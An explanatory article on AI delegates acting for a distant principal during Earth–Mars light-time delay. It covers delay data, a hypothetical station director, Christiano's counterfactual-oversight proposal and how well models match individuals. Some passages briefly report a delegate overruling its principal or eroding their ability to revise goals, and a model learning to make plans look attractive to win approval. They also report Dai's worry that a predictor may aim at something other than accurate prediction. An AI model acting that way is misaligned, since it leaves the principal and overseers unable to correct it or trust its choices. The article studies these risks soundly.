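# Could an AI delegate act for a distant person during light-time delay?

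## Light-time delay and the decisions that cannot wait for an answer

Light-time delay is the time a signal takes to travel between two places at the speed of light. Radio waves already travel at that speed and nothing travels faster, so a better transmitter cannot shorten the delay. It hardly matters between places on the same planet, but between Earth and Mars it lasts minutes. A person on one planet who is responsible for something on the other will therefore sometimes learn of a decision only after the time to make it has passed.

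Space agencies cope with the delay by sending instructions ahead and by having machines stop and wait. They plan to let future crews make more decisions themselves. Alternatively, an AI model trained to reproduce one person's choices could run at the far end and decide as that person would have. The model is the *delegate*, and the person it decides for is the *principal*. No one appears to have tried such a delegate across a real interplanetary delay, so the evidence comes from related subjects: simulated space missions, studies of how well models match individuals, research on human deputies, learning theory, medical ethics and law.

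How useful a delegate would be depends first on how often a decision cannot wait for the principal. That varies with the distance and the kind of decision.

### How long an answer takes

The one-way delay, *d*, is the time a signal takes to travel from one end to the other. The round trip, *R* = 2*d*, is the shortest time in which anyone can ask a question and get an answer. NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?* gives the one-way delays in the table below for the Moon, Mars and Neptune. Those for Jupiter and Saturn are the distances in IMCCE's *The Distances from the Planets to the Earth* divided by the speed of light. IMCCE is the institute in Paris that computes planetary positions.

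| Place | One-way delay (*d*) | Round trip (*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |
| Jupiter | 33 to 54 minutes | about 1 h 6 min to 1 h 47 min |
| Saturn | 67 to 92 minutes | about 2 h 14 min to 3 h 4 min |
| Neptune | about 4 h 10 min | about 8 h 20 min |
| Voyager 1 | about 24 hours | about 48 hours |

Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, crossed one light-day from Earth, about 25.9 billion kilometres, on 18 November 2026. *Voyager 1 reaches one light-day from Earth* (Boucher, 2026) reports that NASA could confirm the crossing only the next day, when the probe's signal arrived. The engineers interviewed in *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance* (Greenwood, 2026) now need about two days to find out whether a command has worked. They generally wait for that result before sending the next command,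 so tracing a fault in five steps takes at least ten days.

The table leaves out the worst case for Mars. About every 26 months the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, an alignment called solar conjunction, and hot gas around the Sun garbles signals that pass too close to it. The length of the gap depends on how close a signal can pass before it is garbled, which varies with the radio frequency. McBrayer, Chai and Judd, in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, assume that contact fails when Mars and the Sun are within 2 degrees of each other in Earth's sky. On that assumption, the conjunctions from 2034 to 2049 cut contact for between 9 and 16 days, 11.75 on average. The average falls to about 3 days with a 1-degree limit and rises to nearly 20 with a 3-degree limit. All four of the crewed missions they modelled had such a gap, either at Mars or on the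 way home. A relay spacecraft far to one side of the Sun could carry messages around it, but this would add about five minutes each way.

Contact can fail in one direction while continuing in the other. During the conjunction of November 2023, NASA sent its Mars spacecraft no commands for two weeks because a corrupted command might have made them do something unexpected. It still received their health reports on all but two of those days, according to *NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low* (2023), from JPL, the laboratory that runs most of these missions. A principal in that position could watch a problem develop on Mars for days and have no safe way to respond.

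Outside conjunction the delay is shorter, but its effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose *d* = 20 minutes, an ordinary value for a crew at Mars, where McBrayer and colleagues find delays of 15 to 21 minutes over a long stay. Something happens at minute 0, and the principal wants 15 minutes to think about it.

| Minute | On Mars | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The event happens and the report sets off | The newest data show Mars 20 minutes earlier |
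| 20 | Events have run on for 20 minutes | The report arrives |
| 35 | Events have run on for 35 minutes | The principal sends an answer; the newest data show Mars at minute 15 |
| 40 | A reply sent at minute 20, with no time for thought, would arrive now | The newest data show Mars at minute 20 |
| 55 | The considered answer arrives | The newest data show Mars at minute 35 |

No answer can reach Mars before minute 40. If the principal takes time *w* to decide, the answer arrives at *R* + *w*, where *R* is the round-trip light time, and each follow-up question adds at least another *R*.

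The answer is also out of date when it arrives, which causes problems even when it comes from the real principal. The newest information it can draw on left Mars at minute 15, and the answer arrives at minute 55. That 40-minute gap never falls below *R*, however fast the principal thinks. Measured from the event, the gap is 55 minutes. NASA researchers who drew up the same timeline of 20, 15 and 20 minutes warned that advice from the ground would be "up to 1 hour outdated". Crews in HERA, a sealed habitat in Houston where NASA simulates long missions, ignored outdated messages from mission control, according to interviews summarised in *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025).

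### Sorting decisions by deadline

The deadline of a decision is the moment after which it no longer makes a difference. If the deadline falls later than *R* + *w*, the principal can decide personally and doesn't need a delegate. Most planning and analysis on a Mars mission is like this. For example, the question of which rock to drill next can go to Earth and back many times.

Other decisions must be made before an answer can arrive, but someone foresaw them. A rule set in advance can settle these, such as one that switches off the heater in the store if the battery drops below a certain charge. The rule needs a trigger that a machine or a crew member can recognise, and a response that the principal would want every time the trigger occurs. Spacecraft already run for weeks on instructions of roughly this sort. When contact with the Curiosity rover stopped from 27 December 2025 to 20 January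 2026, its plan for the whole break had been on board for a couple of weeks (Thompson, 2025, *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4750-4762*).

The best evidence on how far advance instructions can go where people are involved comes from real radio traffic. *Space-to-Ground Communication for Columbus* covers about half a year of voice calls between the ground and Columbus, the European laboratory on the International Space Station. About 36% of the written procedures required a conversation. Almost all of those conversations could have been avoided with better procedures, better equipment on board or by letting the crew work more independently of the ground. The exceptions were calls about faults and unplanned situations, for which live contact was sometimes crucial. However, the station had almost no communication delay, so people had little reason to limit their calls, and the share of avoidable calls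 may reflect habit as much as need.

A delegate is needed only for the remaining decisions, which fall due before *R* has passed and which nobody could reduce to a rule because the right choice depends on details no one foresaw. These may not be very frequent. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) studied past emergencies for NASA, and the slides by Parisi and colleagues for the same work count 33 incidents on the space station between 2001 and 2019 that were urgent, unanticipated and of unknown origin. That is about 1.7 a year, with more in the early years. But the count is a poor guide to how often a delegate would have work, because it covers only equipment faults and leaves out the disputes, requests and passing opportunities that someone in charge would also have to handle.

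Even an urgent decision can sometimes be postponed with a *holding action*, a safe, reversible step that keeps options open until the principal can answer. Parking a rover before conjunction is one example. A good holding action moves the deadline past *R* so that the principal can make the decision. This makes it the first option to look for and the main alternative to a delegate. Holding actions are not always available, since some opportunities pass whatever anyone does, and some machines cannot safely be left as they are.

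### What leaves the ground as the delay grows

Parisi and colleagues asked which of mission control's tasks the crew would have to take over at a given delay. Human spaceflight depends heavily on the ground, where more than 80 specialists watch the space station's data, send it commands and talk its crew through difficult work. The researchers took incidents from the Apollo flights and the space station in which the ground had to act quickly, and worked out where a delay would have broken the exchange between ground and crew.

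The thresholds are round-trip delays. Near zero, ground control has almost full command of the vehicle. At about 3 seconds, the delay for Apollo, the crew must pilot the vehicle. Somewhere between 5 and 10 seconds, ground control can no longer correct a crew member's mistake in time. Between one and five minutes, the crew must make some urgent decisions alone, such as how to restart a critical system that has shut itself down. At around ten minutes, the crew must run the vehicle from moment to moment, while ground control still handles analysis and strategy. The round trip to Mars takes about 6 minutes when the planet is closest, and most of the time it exceeds the ten-minute threshold.

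The researchers call all the thresholds above 3 seconds "notional". The figures come from an informed reading of old transcripts and incident records. Karasinski and colleagues record that when an experiment on the space station added a delay to some tasks, crew members reported lower well-being and poorer communication on those tasks. These self-reports do not show which tasks ground control can no longer handle at a given delay.

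According to the Apollo 13 transcripts, controllers believed after the explosion that one fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module and save the navigation data. Saving the data normally took about 20 minutes, so controllers shortened the procedure as they went, while the three astronauts read steps back, asked for confirmation and raised new questions. Parisi and colleagues doubt that this exchange would have worked with a round-trip delay of even 5 to 14 seconds, the range they expect for the coming Artemis missions to the Moon. With *d* = 20 minutes, Earth would have heard of the problem two minutes after the power ran out.

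For the Mars case, the researchers replayed a cooling failure that happened on the space station in 2013. A pump on one of the station's two cooling loops shut down automatically, and the other loop could not carry the full load. In the real event, one flight controller began restarting the loop at once. Others worked out which systems to switch off and which to move to backup cooling, while the crew carried on with its normal day. Half an hour in, controllers saw that the loop was still too cold and suspected a valve. Four shifts worked around the clock for 12 days to find and fix the fault, which ended in a spacewalk to replace the pump module.

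The replay covers the first two hours with a one-way delay of 20 minutes and a crew of four. Two restart the pump, one carrying out the steps and the other checking. The other two sort through about 30 alarms and decide what to switch off. When the loop stays cold, the crew has to test the valve by hand, because ground controllers would not risk sending commands to a vehicle whose present state they do not know. They would see the minute-30 reading at minute 50, and their advice would reach the crew at minute 70 or later. Parisi and colleagues conclude that the work would overwhelm so small a crew.

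This was only an exercise on paper. The urgent part of the emergency was a holding action to shed heat and protect the equipment. Once that was done, the diagnosis could take 12 days. A 40-minute delay would have slowed it, but the ground could still have helped. But the holding action required judgement, because someone had to choose which systems to give up.

NASA's answer to light-time delay is a more capable crew with better tools. Nothing in its analysis requires a model of an absent person, and the tools alone may help a good deal. In 2012, Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues ran a two-hour stretch of a simulated mission many times, with real astronauts and flight controllers and one-way delays of up to 300 seconds (*Autonomous Mission Operations*). Workload generally rose with the delay. Text messaging, displays that track each procedure, and software that traces faults and recommends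 a remedy reduced it for both groups. With these aids, the crew's workload no longer rose as the delay increased from 50 to 300 seconds.

A fault in a cooling loop is mostly a question of fact, which the people on site can settle if they have the expertise. A delegate has a distinct role only when the decision should be made by someone elsewhere, for example because it spends that person's resources or makes a promise in their name.

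### What simulations have found at Mars-like delays

Experiments on the longest delays are scarce. For their review, *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, Parisi, McTigue and colleagues found 22 papers that met their standards. Four of these studied problem-solving under a Mars-like delay, all at five minutes one way, and none at the maximum of 22 minutes. In a later and wider search, Karasinski and colleagues found 15 spaceflight-relevant studies that varied the delay and reported its effects. The people they interviewed saw the greatest impact on tasks that combine time pressure with back-and-forth collaboration, such as those Apollo 13 required.

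One small study did use a 20-minute delay, and it looked at mission controllers on the ground, whose position is closest to that of a principal. Diamond, Leon and de León (2025), in *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance*, followed them through a single simulated 21-day mission. The controllers finished every task they did in real time, but under the delay 16.7% of tasks went unfinished (12.5% of routine tasks and 33.3% of unexpected ones). Six task forms contained errors under the delay, compared with one in real time. Workload ratings rose from 34.00 to 38.64 for routine tasks and from 52.78 to 58.72 for unexpected ones. Stress did not change significantly with the delay, though controllers reported more of it during unexpected tasks.

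Diamond and colleagues call the study exploratory, and its percentages deserve little weight. If all three refer to delayed tasks, they could come from as few as 30 tasks, of which five were unfinished and only six were unexpected. The workload result is even less certain. *Will Communication Delays Impact Mission Controllers?* (Diamond, 2022), an earlier thesis on two 21-day missions with delays of 10 and 20 minutes, found that fewer tasks were completed but saw no evidence of harm to workload or mood. In both studies, controllers 20 minutes away could still get most of their work done, though some of it failed. That is roughly what one would expect if most tasks on such a mission can wait.

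### A station director with three decisions

In a hypothetical case, a research station on Mars has a director who lives on Earth. The director is the principal, a delegate runs on the station's computers, and *d* is 20 minutes. At minute 0, three matters come up that must each be settled by minute 15.

One decision is whether to reorder tomorrow's work now that an instrument has become free earlier than planned. The schedule closes at minute 15, but the director can reopen it later in the day, so a wrong choice can be reversed.

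Another decision is whether to send the rover to sample a gas plume that has just begun to rise from a nearby vent. The plume will be brief, so a rover that leaves after minute 15 will find nothing. The trip would use up power and working time meant for other research, and the director could not get them back.

The last decision is whether to promise the station's only spare pump to another crew, whose own pump is failing. That crew must choose a repair plan by minute 15 and will base that plan on having the spare if the pump is promised to them. The promise would be binding and would affect people outside the arrangement between the director and the delegate.

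The report of all this reaches Earth at minute 20, five minutes after the three deadlines, so the director cannot answer in time. If nobody acts at the station, the schedule stays as it is, the plume fades, and the other crew plans without the pump. The director may or may not have wanted these outcomes.

The delegate could look for a holding action in each case. Leaving the schedule alone works, since the director can still change it after minute 40. The delegate can do hardly anything about the plume, because a fixed camera could record it but not collect a sample. The delegate could reserve the pump and tell the other crew to expect an answer after minute 40. That leaves the decision to the director, but the other crew still has to choose its repair plan at minute 15, without knowing whether it will get the pump. A wrong guess about the schedule does almost no harm and a wrong promise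 about the pump might do a great deal, so the accuracy a delegate needs before acting will differ from one decision to the next.

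## What a stand-in could be asked to reproduce

None of the three decisions at the station can wait for the director, so a delegate there would have to decide as the director would. "As the director would" can mean at least five things, which can lead to different answers about the same plume. Whoever builds the delegate has to choose one meaning, because it determines what the model learns from and what counts as a mistake.

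### Five targets

*On-the-spot choice* is what the principal would choose if asked at that moment. *Approval* is whatever they would accept if shown a finished plan. *Reflection* is what they would decide after long thought, with time to check facts and hear objections. *Advance orders* are the instructions they gave beforehand. Their *interests* are what would be good for them, whether or not they would choose it.

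Suppose the director loves unexpected finds and has often dropped planned work to pursue one. Three weeks ago, after a run of delays, the director ordered no unplanned rover trips until the season's drilling was finished. A trip to the plume would use power the drilling needs, and the director's job depends on the drilling results.

| Target | What decides the matter | What the rover does |
|---|---|---|
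| On-the-spot choice | The director has chased almost every surprise so far | Goes to the vent |
| Approval | The director would accept a trip to the vent, but would also accept filming the plume from the station | Goes or stays, depending on which plan the delegate puts forward |
| Reflection | After hearing from the drilling team, the director would want a sample at a lower cost in power | Goes to the near edge of the plume and turns back |
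| Advance orders | The director ruled out unplanned trips | Stays |
| Interests | The director's job depends on the drilling | Probably stays |

Approval is the least specific target. The person could approve of several plans, so the delegate still has to choose one, and training on approval also rewards a model for presenting its plans attractively.

Reflection has no natural stopping point. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI systems whose users' preferences change over time, judges a course of events by the preferences the person holds at some later time *T*. It requires a measure to stay below a set limit, and that measure is high when the person, looking back from *T*, would prefer a readily available change to what happened. The result depends on *T*. The director might be delighted with the sample an hour after the trip but wish a month later, with the drilling unfinished,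 that the rover had stayed.

Advance orders need no prediction if the principal had the situation in mind. Here the director was probably thinking of ordinary detours. People also find it hard to put their preferences into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people made 13 choices between lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. One agent received the past choices and another the written instructions. The researchers also had an AI that faced the same problems write instructions. Agents that followed the AI's instructions were substantially more predictive than those that followed people's, and about as predictive as agents given past choices. This suggests that the problem was people's wording, and that written instructions can work when they are precise.

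A delegate that aims at the principal's interests may overrule the principal, which makes it more like a guardian than a stand-in. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that economists already distinguish what people choose from what benefits them, and warns that a delegate could pursue someone's stated objective while gradually reducing their ability to revise it. The director's office adds a further complication, because keeping the job is in the director's interest but isn't obviously what a delegate for the head of a research station should protect.

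On-the-spot choice is the easiest of these to test, since one can put the same case to the principal and the stand-in and compare their answers. Fidelity measures how well those answers match. A model trained on records of behaviour also tends to learn on-the-spot choice, even when its designers have a broader aim. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes personal agents that carry a user's goals and values from task to task. In its formal version, training maximises the average of log π(*o* | *x*, *I*), where *x* is a situation, *o* is what the user did in it, *I* is the system's representation of the user, and π is the probability the model gives to that behaviour. A separate condition limits how far the representation may vary between kinds of task. The model that best predicts what the user did therefore scores highest. If the director repeatedly pursues surprises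 and regrets it, a model trained this way will also pursue them.

### The imagined question

Even once the target is settled, a prediction of what someone would say depends on the imagined question and on what the person would know when asked.

At minute 0, news of the plume has not reached Earth, so a director who knew only what had arrived there would have nothing to decide. The imagined director must therefore know about the plume, and the delegate is predicting how a person would respond to news they have not yet received. But the imagined director can't know everything the delegate knows, because the station may hold thousands of sensor readings and no one could read them in a quarter of an hour. The delegate has to write a summary to include in the question, and the same person might answer differently if it said "a rare plume is rising" rather than "the vent is active again."

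Because of the delay, the delegate also lacks recent news from Earth. If the director learns at minute 0 that the drilling has lost its funding, that news cannot reach the station until minute 20, after the deadline. At best, the delegate can predict what the director would decide if they knew the current situation on Mars but only 20-minute-old news from Earth.

The delegate may also be wrong about the options. It could understand the director's preferences perfectly and still send the rover on a trip that the rover doesn't have enough charge to finish. *Choice via AI* (2026) models an AI that chooses on someone's behalf but may misread which options are available. The paper works out when such an AI will recommend only available options, and when its recommendations will fit the person's preferences.

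A prediction of the director's decision also has to assume what condition the director is in. Minute 0 might fall at three in the morning where the director lives. A faithful prediction for that moment would include the tiredness, which hardly anyone would want to preserve. A prediction that assumes the director is rested and has the chief geologist on the line departs from the actual conditions at minute 0 and comes closer to what the director would decide on reflection. Either prediction could be accurate, so the choice between them needs another basis. The principal could make that choice in advance with a short specification: rested, one page of summary with the raw data on request, a list of the feasible options, 15 minutes to think, and one adviser. Testers could later put real cases to the director under exactly those conditions.

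### The human in the counterfactual loop

In *Human in counterfactual loop*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an arrangement that ties the imagined question to a real one. He had in mind machines that make too many decisions, or make them too fast, for people to review. Human answers are expensive and slow, and a light-time delay makes them slower.

He starts from three familiar kinds of supervision: the machine acts alone, it does what a human tells it, or a human watches and can override it. To these he adds a machine that does what it predicts a human would have told it if it had asked. It works as follows:

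1. When the system faces a decision that calls for human feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads very rarely, for example 0.001% of the time.
2. On heads, it sends a human the relevant context and asks for feedback, which may arrive long after the decision.
3. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts the feedback that the human would eventually give after heads. It acts on that prediction at once.
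4. When real feedback arrives, the predictor can learn from it.

The rare consultations give the predictor a definite target, the answer to a question that a human might really receive, and they keep the human in practice. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai explains what choosing the cases at random guarantees. If the predictor cannot foresee which cases a human will check, those cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest, so good behaviour on them is evidence of good behaviour everywhere.

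A Mars station would need a higher rate. A delegate that faced ten decisions a day and consulted the director on 0.001% of them would do so about once every 27 years. With so few decisions, it could instead send every decision to the director after making it and receive a real answer *R* plus thinking time later.

However, the director would have to answer without knowing what the delegate had done. Dai lists as an essential feature that the predictor's output must not influence the answers it learns from. A director who hears that the rover is already at the vent may well say that this was the right decision. That would be ratification, a later acceptance of something done in the director's name. From such answers, the delegate would learn to treat its own decisions as correct. The station could send the question first and hold back the news until the answer was on its way, but a director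 also needs to know promptly where the rover is.

Christiano claims that, with a strong predictor, every failure comes either from the predictor or from a mistake that would also have happened with a human overseeing the system. For a single decision this is close to true by definition, because if the prediction matches what the human would have said, the system does what it would have done with the human present.

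Predictors can fail in many ways, though. Dai points out that a predictor may perform badly while it adjusts to new conditions, that an approximate model of a person may have values no human has, and that training may produce a model that aims at something other than accurate prediction. Another problem on Dai's list fits the claim less well. A predictor might foresee that a hostile party will take over the source of its feedback, and then correctly predict what will arrive in the director's name, even though the director won't have written it.

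Christiano also suggests the arrangement may be better than live oversight, because a live overseer has to answer quickly, while the AI can predict what the overseer would decide after hours of thought. He thinks this could hold even for a weak predictor when people decide in haste or under emotional pressure. He proposes testing this by recording the circumstances of a decision, having people deliberate on it at length, and seeing whether the AI or a human predicts the result better.

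"Better" in this test means closer to what the director would say on reflection, so a delegate could pass and still be a poor guide to what the director would have said on the spot. The test is still useful if the human competitor is a crew member who knows the director well. The director cannot answer in time, so the delegate has to improve on the crew's guess.

Christiano treated the prediction problem as unsolved. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the summary of a grant project in which Christiano set out to study the idea. One of the project's two stated problems is how to keep a system from doing harm by predicting its operator incorrectly.

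### How accurate "good enough" has to be

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), another AI safety researcher, mostly accepted the claim about where failures come from, provided that "good enough" prediction meant "really actually accurate" and not merely reasonable given the data so far. He imagined ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, but the AI predicts "red" again, which is a sensible guess from the record but an obvious blunder to the human. Similarly, the director might have approved nine rover trips after checking the images for something no one had written down. A delegate that knew only of the nine approvals would approve the tenth trip too, even if the director would have seen a reason in the images to refuse it.

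Yudkowsky worried more about small errors that add up. Suppose a person makes a vital remark in about one round of instructions out of 100. A predictor that always gives the most likely answer would be right 99% of the time but never make the remark. If the person had an independent 1% chance of making it in each round, they would make it at least once in 100 rounds with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Sampling answers in proportion to their probability would restore the frequency, but the remark would come at a random moment, while a real person would probably make it when something was going wrong.

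He also noted that a human might answer differently after seeing the previous 99 questions. This is a gap in Christiano's claim, because a delegate can predict every answer correctly and still make a mistake that live oversight would have prevented. Say the delegate takes ten small amounts of power from the drilling reserve, one after another. The director would agree to any one of them if asked about it alone, so all ten predictions are accurate. But a director who had followed the whole series would have stopped it at the sixth. The remedy is to include the history of earlier decisions in the imagined question.

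Christiano answered in the same exchange that errors about people need not be disastrous. A system that understood humans only as well as they understand each other would still know that nobody would give an order that led to their own death. Its ordinary mistakes would lead to regrettable results, but not to the intelligent pursuit of alien goals. He also thought that a model could learn to flag any instruction to which the human had even a 1% chance of objecting vigorously. Flagging deals with the rare remark more directly than predicting the most likely answer. Yudkowsky still expected that most systems anyone would want to build could not reliably predict their operators at the most critical moments.

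The two were arguing about catastrophes caused by very powerful AI, and Christiano's answer is stronger there than for a delegate. A director already expects the delegate not to kill anyone. Whether a delegate is worth having would depend on how well it avoids errors that Christiano could set aside as regrettable but not catastrophic, such as giving away the only spare pump.

### People choose differently through a delegate

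Experiments by the computer scientist Tom Lenaerts and his colleagues in Belgium suggest that a principal may choose differently when acting through a stand-in than when acting directly. The discussion so far has assumed that the choice would be the same.

*Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021) describes a game played in groups of six. Each player starts with 40 units of money and decides in each of ten rounds how much to put into a common pot. If the pot reaches a target, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, they have a 90% risk of losing it. When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each person picked one of five ready-made agents to play for them, 13 of 15 did, and when people set up their own agent, 7 of 8 did. With so few groups, the difference could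 be chance. Most of the people who had used an agent said they would rather play for themselves next time.

A larger study, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), gave a more mixed result. In it, 460 people played in 115 groups of four, with a 50% risk. Players either chose for themselves each round or programmed an agent beforehand, which they could not correct during the game. Contributions could be 0, 2 or 4 units in some groups and any whole number from 0 to 4 in the others.

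With three options, people who used agents gave more than people who played directly, but reached the target no more often. With five options, they gave about the same amount, but only around half of their groups reached the target, compared with 91% of the groups that played directly. The totals of groups using agents varied widely around the target, and no one could make up a small shortfall in the last rounds.

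People who used agents also reacted differently to failure from those who played directly. All the groups played an unexpected second game, and people who used agents could reprogram them first. After a failed first game, people who used agents raised their contributions, while groups that played directly tended to give very little. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who set up an agent decide in a "cold" state, while those who play round by round react to each other in a "hot" one.

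The direction of the effect depends on the situation. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) reports first results from a study by Terrucha and Nils Köbis, in which people kept full control over how their agents behaved. Delegating made them more generous in a game where one player divides money with another, but less cooperative in three games where the outcome depends on both players' choices.

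These agents followed rules, goals or prompts that people had given them, so the results are evidence about advance orders, not about how well a model can predict someone. But they are still relevant to what a delegate learns from. The promise of the pump resembles these games because helping the other crew means giving something up, and the two stations may need each other again. A delegate trained on the director's calm instructions could treat that crew quite differently from one trained on the director's replies in past disputes, even though both would reflect things the director really did.

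### Whether the stand-in should act at all

In *From Role to Person*, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) describe *twin agents*, which represent a particular person's knowledge and views to colleagues when that person is unavailable. In their view, a twin agent should never impersonate the person or commit actions on their behalf.

That rule is part of Andersson and Elmqvist's definition, but they still see a problem of trust. When an answer looks odd, colleagues cannot tell whether the agent's model of the person is incomplete, the language model made something up, or they simply don't know what the person thinks. Andersson and Elmqvist argue that colleagues can never learn when to trust such an agent, because colleagues have no independent access to the person's views. This argument comes from design discussions before the system was running, not from an experiment. It is also too strong for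 a Mars station outside conjunction, because the director's real answers keep arriving, an hour or so late, and the crew can compare them with the delegate's. Those comparisons would help the crew judge when to trust the delegate on later decisions, though not on the first.

Wu and colleagues take the opposite view and want agents that keep a user's commitments while the user is unavailable. They lay out four levels, from an agent that is a tool to one that makes all the decisions in an agreed area while the user only audits them afterwards. In one of their examples, a project manager's agent postpones an internal launch because of a serious defect, but it cannot change the sales team's promise to a customer. Their safeguards include asking the user when the stakes are high and running extra checks before anything irreversible.

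During a light-time delay, the first of those safeguards has the same effect as refusing, because the answer arrives after the deadline. An agent built this way would probably rearrange the station's schedule on its own and leave the pump alone. A twin agent would tell the crew what the director would probably want in both cases and let them decide. The two positions therefore differ most in practice on small, reversible decisions, where the difference matters least, and at stations with no crew, where a twin agent has no one to advise.

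People who might use such agents are also divided. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of planning end-of-life medical care, one participant would have trusted an agent more than a doctor to carry out her wishes. Others wanted a human to keep responsibility for such decisions, even when they trusted the agent.

It is also unclear whose act a delegate's decision would be. In *Ethics for a Combined Human-Machine Dialogue Agent*, Artstein and Silver (2016) discuss a system that answers museum visitors' questions with recorded clips of a Holocaust survivor. They argue that an answer can count as the survivor's own act if he meant to speak to future visitors in this way and the clip is what he would have chosen to say. They report that about 64% of the answers were apt, 20% were replies such as "please repeat that", and 16% were errors. They compare the errors to honest misunderstandings,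 for which the speaker is not responsible.

A museum visitor who gets an odd answer can ask again. In the pump case, the same reasoning would make the promise the director's own act if the delegate had predicted correctly, and nobody's act if it had not. The other crew would have to choose its repair plan at minute 15 without knowing whether the promise was the director's.

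## How closely current models match one person's choices

If the delegate promises the pump, the other crew will want to know how likely the director would have been to agree, which depends on the delegate's fidelity. Researchers have measured the fidelity of models of several thousand people, mostly on survey questions. In the usual test, a person answers a set of questions, a language model predicts those answers from other information about the person, and the researchers score how well the two sets match.

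### What a score has to beat

A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing what a predictor would score with no information about the person. Suppose nine out of ten station directors would refuse to give away their only spare pump. A program that always answers "refuse" would then be right about 90% of directors. Such a program is an *average-answer baseline*, which gives everyone the typical answer (the most common choice, or the mean if people answer on a scale). If a delegate scores no higher than this baseline, there is no evidence that it has learned anything specific to its principal, and the station could instead ask what directors generally do.

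The other point of comparison is *retest agreement*, how often people give the same answer when asked again, usually two to four weeks later. It is below 100% because people change their minds, misread questions and answer carelessly when they have no firm view. Studies often divide a model's accuracy by retest agreement, which can make a weak result look strong. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) recalculated one evaluation in which models of particular people had seemed to do well. The models' accuracy was 89.0% of retest agreement, but the average-answer baseline reached 92.6%.

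Retest agreement isn't a strict upper limit either. Someone who would say yes to a request on 80% of occasions gives the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while a predictor that always says "yes" is right 80% of the time. A model could therefore beat retest agreement and still make mistakes, though none of the models described below does so. A more useful number is how far a model gets from the baseline towards retest agreement:

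share of the gap closed = (model − baseline) / (retest − baseline)

### Interviews help with opinions, but not with money

The most encouraging results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), since rewritten to use newer models. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. They repeated these measures two weeks later. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different amounts of this material and told it to answer as the person would. They withheld the person's answer to each question the model had to predict, and dropped any of these questions that overlapped closely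 with the interview or with other survey questions.

| Predictor | Accuracy on the General Social Survey | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Model given demographics only | 60.4% | 5% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Model given the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 67% |
| Smaller model, fine-tuned, given the interview and surveys | 75.2% | 79% |
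| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The 2024 version of the paper reported 85%, which was accuracy divided by retest agreement. By the same measure, the current version's result is 92%, but always guessing the most common answer scores 75%.

A delegate built from a staff profile would apparently do little better than guessing what most people say, while one built from a long interview would do much better. It may not need the whole interview. Removing a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten questions and grounds for inferring the answers to about another four in ten.

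The fine-tuned result is less relevant to a delegate. Fine-tuning is extra training on examples, and here the examples included other participants' answers to the same questions the model was tested on. A station would rarely have answers from many other directors to the question its delegate faces, such as how to respond to this plume.

The results were different for games that test how players divide money, trust each other, contribute to a common fund or cooperate when cheating would earn them more. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The model's error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with two hours of interview and a long set of survey answers, so the interviews and surveys did not improve the prediction. People's own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Fine-tuning reduced the model's error to 0.24, but it did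 so by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone.

Park and colleagues attribute the failure to what they call hyper-rationality, meaning that the model's choices were closer than people's to those that earn the most money. They suggest that interviews show what people say they value, but not how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. The games were short and the sums presumably small, so they were very different from running a station. But the promise of the pump is a choice about giving something up for others, and in that respect it is more like these games than a question about confidence in Congress.

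### Telling one person from another

A harder test uses questions quite unlike the ones whose answers the model was given. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues recruited 1,784 people who had each already answered more than 500 questions for a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (2025). They ran 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, privacy and sharing misinformation. For each of 164 outcomes, they compared the person's response with that of a "digital twin", a language model given the person's earlier answers.

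The twins were scored on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. Correlation is computed across people for each question, and it is high if the people who gave higher answers have twins that did too.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
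| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The question and demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The question and all earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Going from 14 demographic facts to more than 500 answers raised accuracy by 0.002, which could be chance. The correlation rose to 0.197, but that accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1, whose best setting reached 0.232.

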